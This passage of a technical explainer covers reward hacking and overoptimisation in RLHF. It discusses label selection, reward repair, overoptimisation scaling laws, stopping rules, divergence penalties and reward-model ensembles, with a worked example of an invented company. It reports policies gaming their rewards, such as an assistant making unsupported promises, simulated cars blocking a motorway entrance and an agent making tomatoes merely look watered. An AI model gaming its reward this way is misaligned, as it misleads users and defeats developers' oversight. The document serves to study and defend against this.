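Computing the gap requires the true answer, so Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers to help choose which questions to label. The classifiers' inputs include the policy's internal activations, the lengths of the attempts and how the answers are divided. The first estimates whether the vote is right. The questions with the most reliable votes stay in training, with their scores scaled down by the estimated reliability. The second estimates the gap for the remaining questions. Those with the largest estimates get human labels, and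 the others are dropped. Each new label is also used to train the classifiers.

In the main experiments, each method could label 20% of the questions. Accuracy is the average over six maths tests for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

| How the labelled questions were chosen | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| At random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
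| Most divided answers | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| Least probable attempts | 22.2% | 32.7% | 36.2% |
| Largest true gap (needs all the answers) | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| The two classifiers | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All questions labelled | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labelling a random fifth of the questions and using votes for the rest was hardly better than having no labels. *TraPO* also reports a small effect from mixing labelled and unlabelled questions. The random method here did not filter the unlabelled questions by their histories, so the table doesn't show how that filter would have compared.

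Choosing questions by uncertainty was no more dependable. On a set of logic puzzles, labelling the questions with the most divided answers, rather than randomly chosen ones, raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.5% to 29.8% but lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 29.6% to 12.8%.

The classifiers did better than the true gap they were trained to estimate, probably because they also discarded doubtful questions, more than half of the total, while the other methods in the table trained on every remaining vote. When Wang and colleagues removed the vote-scored questions from the other methods, all of them improved. Choosing the labels well also mattered, since replacing the second classifier with a random choice reduced accuracy. But a developer with few labels can get part of the benefit just by not training on doubtful votes.

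The classifiers need many labels. With 64 questions per step and a fifth of them labelled, 100 judgements would last about eight steps. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and all the tasks were maths or logic with short answers.

Yang and colleagues describe a procedure for smaller budgets. It ranks the unlabelled questions by uncertainty and has people label a few at intervals along the whole ranking. These labels show how often the policy is right at each level of uncertainty, which helps set two cut-offs. Questions below the lower cut-off are probably mastered and are removed from the training set. Those between the cut-offs get an automatic reward, and the most uncertain get priority for further labels. Labelling some of the confident questions can reveal ones that the policy answers unanimously but wrongly, which the procedure would otherwise discard as mastered.

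### Judging what the policy now produces

When a task has no short correct answer, labellers rate or compare outputs, so the developer has to choose which outputs to label as well as which questions. Rating more old outputs would make the reward model better at scoring outputs the policy no longer produces. The Pong agent trained with a reward model fitted only to early comparisons avoided losing points but did not try to score.

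To *refresh* a reward model, developers repeatedly sample outputs from the current policy, have people compare them, add the comparisons to the old ones, refit the reward model and continue training the policy. They keep the old comparisons because otherwise the refitted model could lose what it had learned about earlier faults, and the policy could return to them.

A common way to choose which outputs to label is to fit several reward models and select pairs on which they disagree. This has the same weakness as labelling cases where the votes are divided. If all the models learned from the same 600 judgements that longer answers are better, they will agree about a padded answer, and it won't be sent to a human for labelling.

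Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, chose pairs by a different rule. Their method, preference-based reward repair, starts with a reward that someone has written by hand and learns a correction to it. It also needs a *reference policy*, such as an older system or a simple rule, which need not be very good. Each round has four steps:

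1. Train a policy on the current reward, which is the original reward plus the correction so far.
2. Run both this policy and the reference policy.
3. Have people compare episodes from one with episodes from the other.
4. Refit the correction to all the comparisons collected so far.

If the policy has found a way to game the reward, its episodes get high scores but lose the comparisons. The method therefore directs labels to where the reward is wrong and the policy is already exploiting the error.

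Comparisons alone don't determine the correction. Suppose the reward gives a gamed episode 10 points and an honest one 4, and people prefer the honest one. Lowering the first by 7 points or raising the second by 7 would fit their choice equally well. But the honest episode may come from a mediocre reference policy, and raising its reward would teach the new policy to be mediocre too. The method therefore minimises a sum of three terms, where g is the total correction to an episode:

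- the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which is small when the corrected reward predicts people's choices
- λ₁ times the average of g² for both episodes, over pairs that the original reward ranked correctly
- λ₂ times the average of g² for the preferred episode, over pairs that it ranked wrongly

The second term leaves the reward unchanged where it already works. The third penalizes raising the honest episode's reward more than lowering the gamed episode's reward. The weights on both terms shrink over time, in case the original reward was wrong in some other way.

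Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with known reward hacks. In one, a reward for average speed led self-driving cars to block a motorway entrance so that no slower traffic could join. In another, an agent meant to water tomatoes instead went to a spot from which they all looked watered. The other tasks involved pandemic restrictions and insulin doses.

After two updates, the repaired reward produced better policies than any other method on three of the four tasks and matched the best on traffic. By the end, it equalled or beat the other methods on all four tasks and did better than the reference policy on each. The other methods included learning a reward from scratch and learning a similar correction from the pairs with the most uncertain predictions. With the new three-term loss, the uncertainty-based method performed as well only on traffic, so the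 choice of comparisons mattered separately from the loss. The method also did well with a random reference policy, presumably because comparing a hack with ordinary behaviour is enough to expose it.

The paper also proves that if a round leaves the policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy by the true reward. The proof assumes three things, none of which holds exactly for real comparisons: people compare every possible pair of episodes, they make no mistakes, and they judge each episode by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour.

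The experiments were also easier than real labelling because a program simulated all the preferences from the true reward, with some random error but without the blind spots of human raters. An episode of the insulin task has 5,760 steps, and a person probably could not compare two of them reliably. On that task, longer training against the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse again. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test the idea on language models, though it carries over naturally, with the model from before training as the reference policy and two answers to the same question as the pair.

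### Spending 100 further judgements

Suppose the invented company gets money for 100 more judgements halfway through training. It leaves the watch and audit sets untouched. Of its 20,000 questions, about 5,000 have short answers, which it scores by majority vote. A reward model scores the answers to the other 15,000. A program now looks up the return period, which accounted for 12 of the 15 wrong votes in the earlier check of 100 questions.

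The remaining votes are wrong on only 3 or 4 questions in 100, so if staff wrote reference answers for 100 random short-answer questions, they would correct the rewards for only 3 or 4 of them. Choosing questions with divided votes might raise this to 25 questions. At eight attempts per question, that would change the rewards of 200 outputs in each pass.

The reward model has a bigger problem. A fifth of the assistant's longer answers now promise that everything will be sorted out soon, and the reward model gives an answer about 2 extra points for it. The promise affects some 24,000 of the 120,000 longer answers in each pass. The company doesn't know this yet, so it divides the judgements as follows:

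| Judgements | Task for the staff |
|---|---|
| 60 | Compare the current and original assistants' answers, on questions where the reward has risen most |
| 20 | Make the same comparison on random questions |
| 20 | Write reference answers for short-answer questions with unanimous votes |

Staff see the two answers in random order, without knowing which assistant wrote each one. They compare 40 pairs in each of two rounds, and the company refits the reward after each round. The first round contains 30 pairs with large rises in reward. In 20 of these, the main difference is the promise, and staff prefer the answer without it in 16 of those 20.

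Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 16 choices out of 20 against the promise mean that it should lower an answer's score by ln(16/4), or about 1.4 points. The reward model currently adds 2, so the correction is about −3.4. The standard error is 1/√(20 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 0.56 points, which gives a 95% range from roughly −2.3 to −4.5. Even the smallest correction in that range removes the advantage that the promise gives an answer. Twenty comparisons are enough for the company to estimate this one number, though far too few to fit a new reward model.

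The correction should apply only to promises that nothing in the order supports, since some customers' problems will be solved soon. Staff can write down that condition after reading the 20 pairs, which is an advantage of having people read the outputs, not just a score.

The second round uses outputs produced after the correction, because the assistant may have learned to exploit another fault in the reward by then. Only the 20 random pairs give a rough estimate of how often people prefer the current assistant overall, because the company picked the other 60 for their suspicious gains.

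The 20 reference answers can reveal errors that divided votes and the corrective advantage gap would both miss. If a tenth of the unanimous votes are wrong, the chance of finding at least one wrong vote among 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. One error may be enough to identify a shared cause, as with the return period.

If the check had found the votes wrong on 40 questions in 100, even reference answers to randomly chosen questions would have corrected a reward 40% of the time. The company should then have moved much of the budget to those answers or stopped training on the votes.

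## Deciding how far to optimise against the reward

A corrected reward model still contains errors, and stronger optimisation makes them matter more. A developer therefore has to decide how many candidates to draw in best-of-n sampling, or how far reinforcement learning may move the policy from its starting point.

### The experiment that measured overoptimisation

Measuring when true reward starts to fall would take too many human labels, so Gao and colleagues used the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in, which they called the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs by marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised policies against each smaller model and recorded both that model's reward and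 the gold reward.

The gold reward rose at first and then fell. The researchers plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found a formula for each method:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the average gain in gold reward, log is the natural logarithm, and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. Roughly, α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β describes how much the reward model's errors reduce the gain later. Larger reward models had a smaller β.

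For best-of-n, the slope of the gold reward is α − 2βd. The reward peaks where this slope is zero, at d = α/(2β), and its maximum is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum reward, but that is the value of d at the peak.) If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold reward peaks at 1 when the KL divergence is 4 nats, which is about best-of-150, and falls to 0.66 by best-of-60,000.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the height is β × e^(α/β − 1). The exponential makes this peak hard to predict from early training. If α/β is 3, the peak is at d² = 55 nats, and if it is 3.3, the peak is at 99 nats. A developer who misjudges the ratio by 10% could therefore stop far too early or far too late.

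Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The other formula can't be right for very small d, where its slope is infinite.

They also worked out what refreshing the reward model should do. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the total gain is

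k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

This moves the peak k times further out and makes it k times higher, provided that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add together. A developer who divides a fixed set of comparisons among the stages breaks the first assumption. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction.

### KL penalties and small datasets

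Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller distance but did not raise the gold reward at any given distance, so it worked like early stopping. It did raise the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two rewards. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

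Stopping training at the right time can matter more than having a KL penalty. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), Llama 2 training runs that were stopped when an automatic detector reported reward hacking beat runs with a KL penalty, as judged by GPT-4. The paper attributes this to the penalty restricting the policy too much.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing, and optimising against them gained little. Repeating the same data hardly helped. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes gave 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

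This threshold was found with GPT-3 models from 2022. Larger models did not pass it much earlier, although the researchers mention that other internal OpenAI results disagreed. A developer using a newer model on a narrow task should measure the reward model's accuracy directly instead of assuming that 600 comparisons are too few.

### What best-of-n costs in KL divergence

The cost of best-of-n depends only on n. Rank all the outputs the starting policy might produce by proxy reward, and let u be an output's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random output is equally likely to have any u. The best of n has a position below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the winners:

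log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

because log u averages −1/n among the winners. The table compares this cost with the gain that best-of-n would bring if the reward were perfect and quality followed a normal distribution.

| n | Cost in nats | Gain with a perfect reward, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.2 |

The derivation assumes that no two outputs tie. When outputs repeat, the formula is only an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as one. The examples in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) show the exact divergence levelling off while the formula keeps growing. For instance, if the best answer has a probability of 1% before selection, the divergence can't exceed 4.6 nats for any n, but the formula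 gives 8.2 at n = 10,000.

### Why KL divergence cannot compare optimisers

The KL divergence at the best n for best-of-n can't be reused as the limit for reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for the same improvement and for the same amount of overoptimisation. Best-of-n only selects among outputs of the starting policy, while reinforcement learning changes the policy repeatedly, and many of the changes have nothing to do with the reward.

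KL divergence measures how much training has changed the probabilities of an assistant's answers, whatever effect the change has on customers. Suppose an assistant starts one answer in 1,000 with "Good day", and training makes it start every answer that way. The KL divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is more than that of best-of-1,000, yet the answers are no better or worse. If training instead raises the share of answers with a false promise from 0.1% to 10% and changes nothing else, the KL divergence is only 0.37 nats, less than that of best-of-3.

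KL divergence is still useful within a single method. The smaller and larger policies that Gao and colleagues compared reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. The average proxy reward works better for comparing the two methods. The gold reward curves looked much more alike when plotted against it, though reinforcement learning gained less gold reward at first and eventually reached a higher peak.

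### How the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but could not give a simple rule for how much. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

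Their theory describes a simplified world. Every possible response has its own independent true reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p, so p measures how much the responses to different prompts overlap. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards, and comparisons are the only way to learn about them. No policy can then gain more than

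σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof limits the gain in two ways. The first uses the KL budget. Let R be the chosen response's reward, measured from the average. For any positive number t, a standard inequality states that the average of tR under the trained policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^(tR) under the starting policy. Since the starting policy ignores rewards, R is normal there and the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

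gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing another gains nothing on average. At best, optimisation picks the response with the highest reward among the 2pM, and the expected maximum of that many normal values grows only as the square root of log(2pM).

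| Comparisons | Ceiling if all responses suit all prompts (p = 1) | Ceiling if 1% do (p = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.8 standard deviations | 2.3 |
| 300,000 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

With full overlap, 500 times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by only 37%.

To show that the rule has the right form, Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset that comes within a constant factor of the ceiling. For M comparisons, they take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair. With 600 comparisons, this ranks 34 responses, and the best is on average 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. With 300,000, it ranks 774 responses, and the best is on average 3.2 above. Fixing the pairs in advance is wasteful. With error-free labels, a knockout tournament of 600 comparisons would find the best of 601 responses, at about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean.

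The theory suggests letting K grow in proportion to log(pM). With 600 comparisons and full overlap, the two limits meet at log 1,201, or 7.1 nats, which is about best-of-3,300. A larger budget can't raise the ceiling beyond that point, but this doesn't guarantee that best-of-3,000 is safe. In the construction, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each reward given the comparisons, so optimising it too hard doesn't help but does no harm. Real reward models can be confidently wrong, so true reward can start to fall much earlier.

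### Testing the rule on reward models

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 varied prompts, they sampled 600 responses, paired them into 300 comparisons and had the gold model label them. They fitted proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they found the highest average gold reward that any n could reach.

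These are the fits for the smallest proxy with error-free labels. An R² of 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Form of the gain | R² |
|---|---|
| a + b√(log M) | 0.992 |
| a + b log M | 0.990 |
| a + b√M | 0.803 |
| a + bM | 0.571 |

Across all proxies, the square-root-logarithmic rule had an R² between 0.970 and 0.992 with error-free labels. When the researchers added random errors to about a third of the labels, R² was between 0.947 and 0.963. The results were similar when they replaced best-of-n with a calculation that approximates ideal reinforcement learning under a KL penalty.

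There is strong evidence that growth is very slow, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Plain log M fits the smallest proxy about as well as the square root of log M does, and slightly better when the labels contain errors. The square-root form fits significantly better for the two larger proxies with error-free labels. A developer can use either version to plan a labelling budget. Under the square-root form, going from 600 to 1,200 comparisons brings 13% of the improvement from going to 300,000, and going to 6,000 brings 41%.

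This is harder to apply to small budgets because each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset, with 600 comparisons, covered only two prompts. The same number of comparisons spread over 600 customer questions could teach a reward model much more. The researchers also chose the best n using the gold reward on the test prompts, which a developer can't do without labels. The fits describe the peak's height but don't test the rule for where to stop.

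Aouad and colleagues took all the preferences from a model and trained no policy, leaving human labels and real policy training to future work. The theory also doesn't account for what a language model has already learned about good writing, so its ceilings don't strictly apply to a reward model built from one.

### Methods without a separate reward model

Some developers avoid fitting a reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. The best-known method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), uses the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β), the same result that explains majority-vote training. Solving for the reward gives

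r(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + a constant

The constant cancels when developers compare two outputs for the same input, so they can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust the policy until the formula predicts people's choices. This method still uses a reward, which the policy itself defines.

This doesn't prevent overoptimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the share of comparisons the model won rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. With a loose KL constraint, the best version often came a quarter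 of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while IPO with the largest model showed little or no decline.

The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, the shape used for best-of-n, had a similar error. The results are therefore better evidence for the rise and fall than for the precise curve. The usual training statistics also did not show when to stop. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implied reward was much related to summary quality.

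One reason is that comparisons constrain only the outputs being compared. Suppose one person prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged answer C. Suppose also that the starting policy gives A and B equal probability. DPO's loss is lowest whenever A and B remain equally likely, so a policy that produces A, B and C with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% has the same loss as one with 1%, 1% and 98%. The data therefore does not prevent training from moving almost all the probability to an answer that nobody has judged. Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods shifted substantial probability to unseen outputs in a small artificial task.

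### Setting a budget before training

Neither theory nor training statistics reveal the peak, so a developer needs some trusted scores to find it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate the result of best-of-n for every n from one set of outputs with both proxy and true rewards. The method converts each proxy reward to a quantile u, weights the true reward at each quantile by n × u^(n−1), and finds the n with the highest weighted average. It located the peak in their tests, but they had gold rewards for millions of outputs.

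A developer with few labels can apply the same idea to broad bands. The invented company could draw 1,000 outputs for each of 200 questions, rank each question's outputs by proxy reward, and spend the 200 judgements of its pre-training test on one output per question. Staff rate 50 outputs from each of four bands:

| Band, by proxy reward | Rated good |
|---|---|
| Lowest 90% | 60% |
| Next 9% | 75% |
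| Next 0.9% | 70% |
| Top 0.1% | 30% |

The chance that the winner falls in a band is the upper limit of u raised to the power n, minus the lower limit raised to the power n. Weighting the four shares by these chances gives the expected result:

| n | 1 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good winners | 61% | 69% | 72% | 68% | 45% |

The best estimate is about best-of-30, which has a KL divergence of 2.4 nats. Fifty ratings per band are too few to reliably separate 30 from 100, but they clearly show that 1,000 is too many. When two values are this close, the smaller one needs fewer samples and relies less on the top band.

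The company should calculate the whole curve instead of raising n until the first decline. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as n grows, any bounded true reward either moves in one direction or has a single turning point. This is too general, because true reward can turn more than once. Suppose outputs are good only if u is between 0.5 and 0.8 or between 0.99 and 0.999. The share of winning outputs that are good is 41% at n = 2, falls to 16% at n = 15, rises to 69% at n = 300 and falls again to 37% at n = 1,000. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if true reward rises and then falls with proxy reward, but that is only a reasonable guess for many reward models.

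For reinforcement learning, the company can use the average proxy reward of the best-of-30 winners as a provisional limit. When the assistant's average reaches that limit, staff should check its answers before training continues. The limit is provisional because reinforcement learning may have a higher peak than best-of-n. It may also produce exploits that the starting policy never did, in which case true reward falls before the assistant's average reaches the limit.

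### When to stop

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that quality may fall while the proxy reward is still rising. A rising reward is therefore no reason to continue, and a stopping rule needs evidence that was not used in the optimisation.

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple rule that stops training after two consecutive falls in a separate quality score and keeps the best earlier version. The tests used simulated training runs and checked the score after every 15% of training. In 60% of the RLHF runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the rest, it kept improving.

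| Random error in each check (standard deviation) | Stopped runs that were overoptimising | Overoptimising runs that the rule stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 91% | 89% |
| 0.12 | 81% | 70% |

Stopping after one fall halted too many runs, while waiting for four falls almost never halted any. A rule based on the training loss levelling off detected only 38% of the overoptimising runs, because the loss levelled off in healthy runs too. These curves are much tidier than real ones, and Zhang and colleagues say the main missing step is a test on real training records.

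Human checks are noisy when labels are few. If the invented company splits its watch set of 200 judgements into five checks of 40, the share of good answers in each check has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the company could easily miss a real fall from 72% to 66%.

Direct comparisons make better use of the judgements, because both answers are to the same question. At five evenly spaced points in training, staff compare the current assistant with the best earlier version on 40 new random questions, without knowing which is which. If they prefer the current version on at least 21 questions, it becomes the best version. If they prefer it on 16 or fewer, training stops and the company restores the best version. Otherwise training continues.

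| How often people really prefer the current version | Chance that one check stops training |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 40% | 57% |
| 35% | 80% |

The rule rarely stops a run that is still improving. If people continue to prefer the current version only 40% of the time, two checks have an 81% chance of stopping the run. Comparing the current version with the best one, rather than the previous one, also reveals a slow decline whose individual steps are too small to notice.

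Evenly spaced checks suit reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Its square root, d, therefore grew roughly in proportion to the steps, so checks at equal step intervals are about equally spaced in d along the reward curve.

The company should fix the limits of 16 and 21 before training starts. If staff can change them after seeing a disappointing result, they will tend to find a reason to continue. Random questions will miss most rare exploits, as the earlier calculation with one exploit in a thousand outputs suggests. Passing a check is therefore evidence only about the assistant's typical answers.

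## Changing the training objective so that errors pay less

Stopping training early limits the damage from a flawed reward, but it also prevents any further useful learning. Developers can instead change the training objective to lower an output's reward when that reward is likely to be wrong. Existing methods estimate this from how far the policy has moved from its starting point, whether several reward models disagree, where an output lies among the reward model's internal features, or how the output differs from human examples. All of these signs also cast doubt on some good outputs, so every method loses some useful learning.

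### Distance from the starting policy

The usual KL penalty subtracts β × KL(π ‖ π₀) from the average proxy reward, where π is the policy being trained and π₀ is the starting policy. The best policy then gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β). An answer that the starting policy gives one time in 1,000 must score β × ln 999 higher than the other answers to make up half of all outputs. With β = 0.2, that is about 1.4 points. The penalty holds back newly discovered correct answers as well as newly discovered exploits, because both need the same lead in reward.

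*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a last-resort hedge, because it limits how far a policy can move to exploit a bad reward but doesn't improve the reward. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty works like early stopping. Some recent large training runs with rule-based rewards have succeeded without the penalty.

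The penalty can also fail completely. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that when the starting policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. For example, suppose that one output in t² has a proxy reward above t, for every t above 1. A policy raises the share of outputs above some chosen t to 10/t and otherwise behaves as before:

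| t | Share of outputs above t, after training | KL divergence in nats | Rise in average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | about 20 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | about 20 |

If rewards were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the average reward could rise by at most 0.4 at K = 0.08 nats, according to the ceiling σ√(2K) from the previous section. In the heavy-tailed case, nearly all outputs are the same as before training, so the average true reward hardly changes. The main failure is that training achieves almost nothing while the proxy reward looks excellent.

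If the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the expected true reward without limit. The researchers examined two open reward models, and the scores looked light-tailed on text written by a language model. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors, but the researchers doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

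Capping the reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but it gives every output above the cap the same reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) keeps the reward uncapped and replaces KL with Rényi divergence, which prevents unlimited reward inflation for a broad class of tails. Neither change stops ordinary reward hacking. For example, policies still overoptimise majority-vote rewards, even though these never exceed 1.

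### Penalising rare outputs more heavily

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a penalty based on the *χ² (chi-squared) divergence*, which is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 over the trained policy's outputs. Their objective is

average proxy reward − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²(π ‖ π₀)

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward on the starting policy's outputs, and r is its correlation with the true reward on those outputs. A better proxy needs a weaker penalty.

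The χ² divergence separates two changes that KL treats alike:

| Change in the assistant's answers | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that open with a clear summary rise from 50% to 90% | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Answers with a false promise rise from 0.1% to 10% | 0.37 | 9.8 |

Exploits are often rare before training, so they tend to receive a larger penalty. A correct method that the model seldom used before training receives an equally large penalty.

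The objective comes from a guarantee. Let g be the rise in the average proxy reward, in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the true reward, in its own standard deviations, rises by at least

(g − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the exact worst case over every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. The result is easiest to see by splitting the true reward into r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × W, where W is the part that the proxy doesn't predict. Both rewards and W have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the starting policy's outputs. Training raises the first part by r × g. It can lower the average of W by at most √(χ² − g²), because √χ² is the standard deviation of the ratio π/π₀ and the proxy already accounts for g of it. Training should therefore maximise

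r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

For best-of-n, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1. With quality and noise of equal variance, as in the earlier example, r is 0.71 and the two guarantees are:

| n | Proxy gain | Gain guaranteed by Laidlaw and colleagues | Worst case of Liu and colleagues | Gain if the noise is normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.09 |
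| 100 | 2.51 | −3.5 | −2.9 | 1.77 |

A developer who relied only on the worst-case guarantee would stop at best-of-3 or best-of-4 and give up more than half of the gain from best-of-100 when the noise is harmless. But the guarantee covers rare exploits nobody has seen. It also needs few labels, because the correlation r is measured only on the starting policy's outputs. A hundred ratings of random outputs would be enough to estimate a correlation of 0.7 to within about 0.1.

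The guarantee is of little use for long texts. If training makes each of an answer's 200 tokens 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times as likely, and its χ² penalty is enormous. In their language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues tried penalties as weak as one ten-thousandth of σ, far below what the theorem requires for any realistic r. At each penalty's best strength, the median gold reward was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 before training and 9.16 with no penalty. The difference between χ² and KL is smaller than the standard deviation across KL runs, which was 0.27.

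The larger gains came in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy could stay close to the starting policy in every decision and still lead patients to very different glucose levels. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalized divergence in the situations each policy reached, as well as in its actions. This achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward, while penalizing divergence in actions alone achieved none. The two measures are the same for a chatbot that writes one answer, but they differ for an assistant that uses tools or holds a long conversation.

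In their experiments, Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case rewards than those of Laidlaw and colleagues, while the true rewards were comparable. The worst-case comparison gives the new method an advantage, because it trains on the same worst case used to score it. Liu and colleagues also found no principled way to choose r without knowing the true reward, and searched over several values for each task.

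### Disagreement between reward models

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that score the same output. Training can use one of three combined rewards:

- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three approximate one formula,

−β × ln(average of e^(−r/β) over the models)

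where β is the strength of the KL penalty. The formula approaches the mean when β is large and the lowest score when β is small. Expanding it to second order gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

In this invented example, the company has trained three reward models on its judgements:

| Answer | Scores from the three models | Mean | Lowest | Formula with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and concise | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
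| Full of irrelevant order codes | 7.0, 0.5, 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Padded to three times its length | 4.0, 3.9, 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.00 |

Only one of the three models gives the answer with order codes an inflated score. Using the mean score still ranks that answer above the good one, but using the lowest score or the formula does not. All three models overrate padding because they learned from the same comparisons, so no rule based on disagreement between them can detect that error.

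If each model's error has a shared part and a part of its own, averaging k models leaves a variance of

shared variance + own variance / k

so more models reduce only the second term. Training each model on a separate third of the judgements would make the chance patterns differ, but each model would then learn from a third of an already small set. It also wouldn't help with anything that all the raters overlooked.

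Taking the lowest score also penalises good answers. If three unbiased models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 on an unfamiliar answer, the lowest score is on average 0.85 points too low. A familiar answer on which the models agree loses almost nothing, so training favours familiar answers.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) recount the two main earlier findings in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Coste and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking when a larger reward model serves as the gold reward. The same year, Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies still exploit irrelevant features when all of an ensemble's members agree on them.

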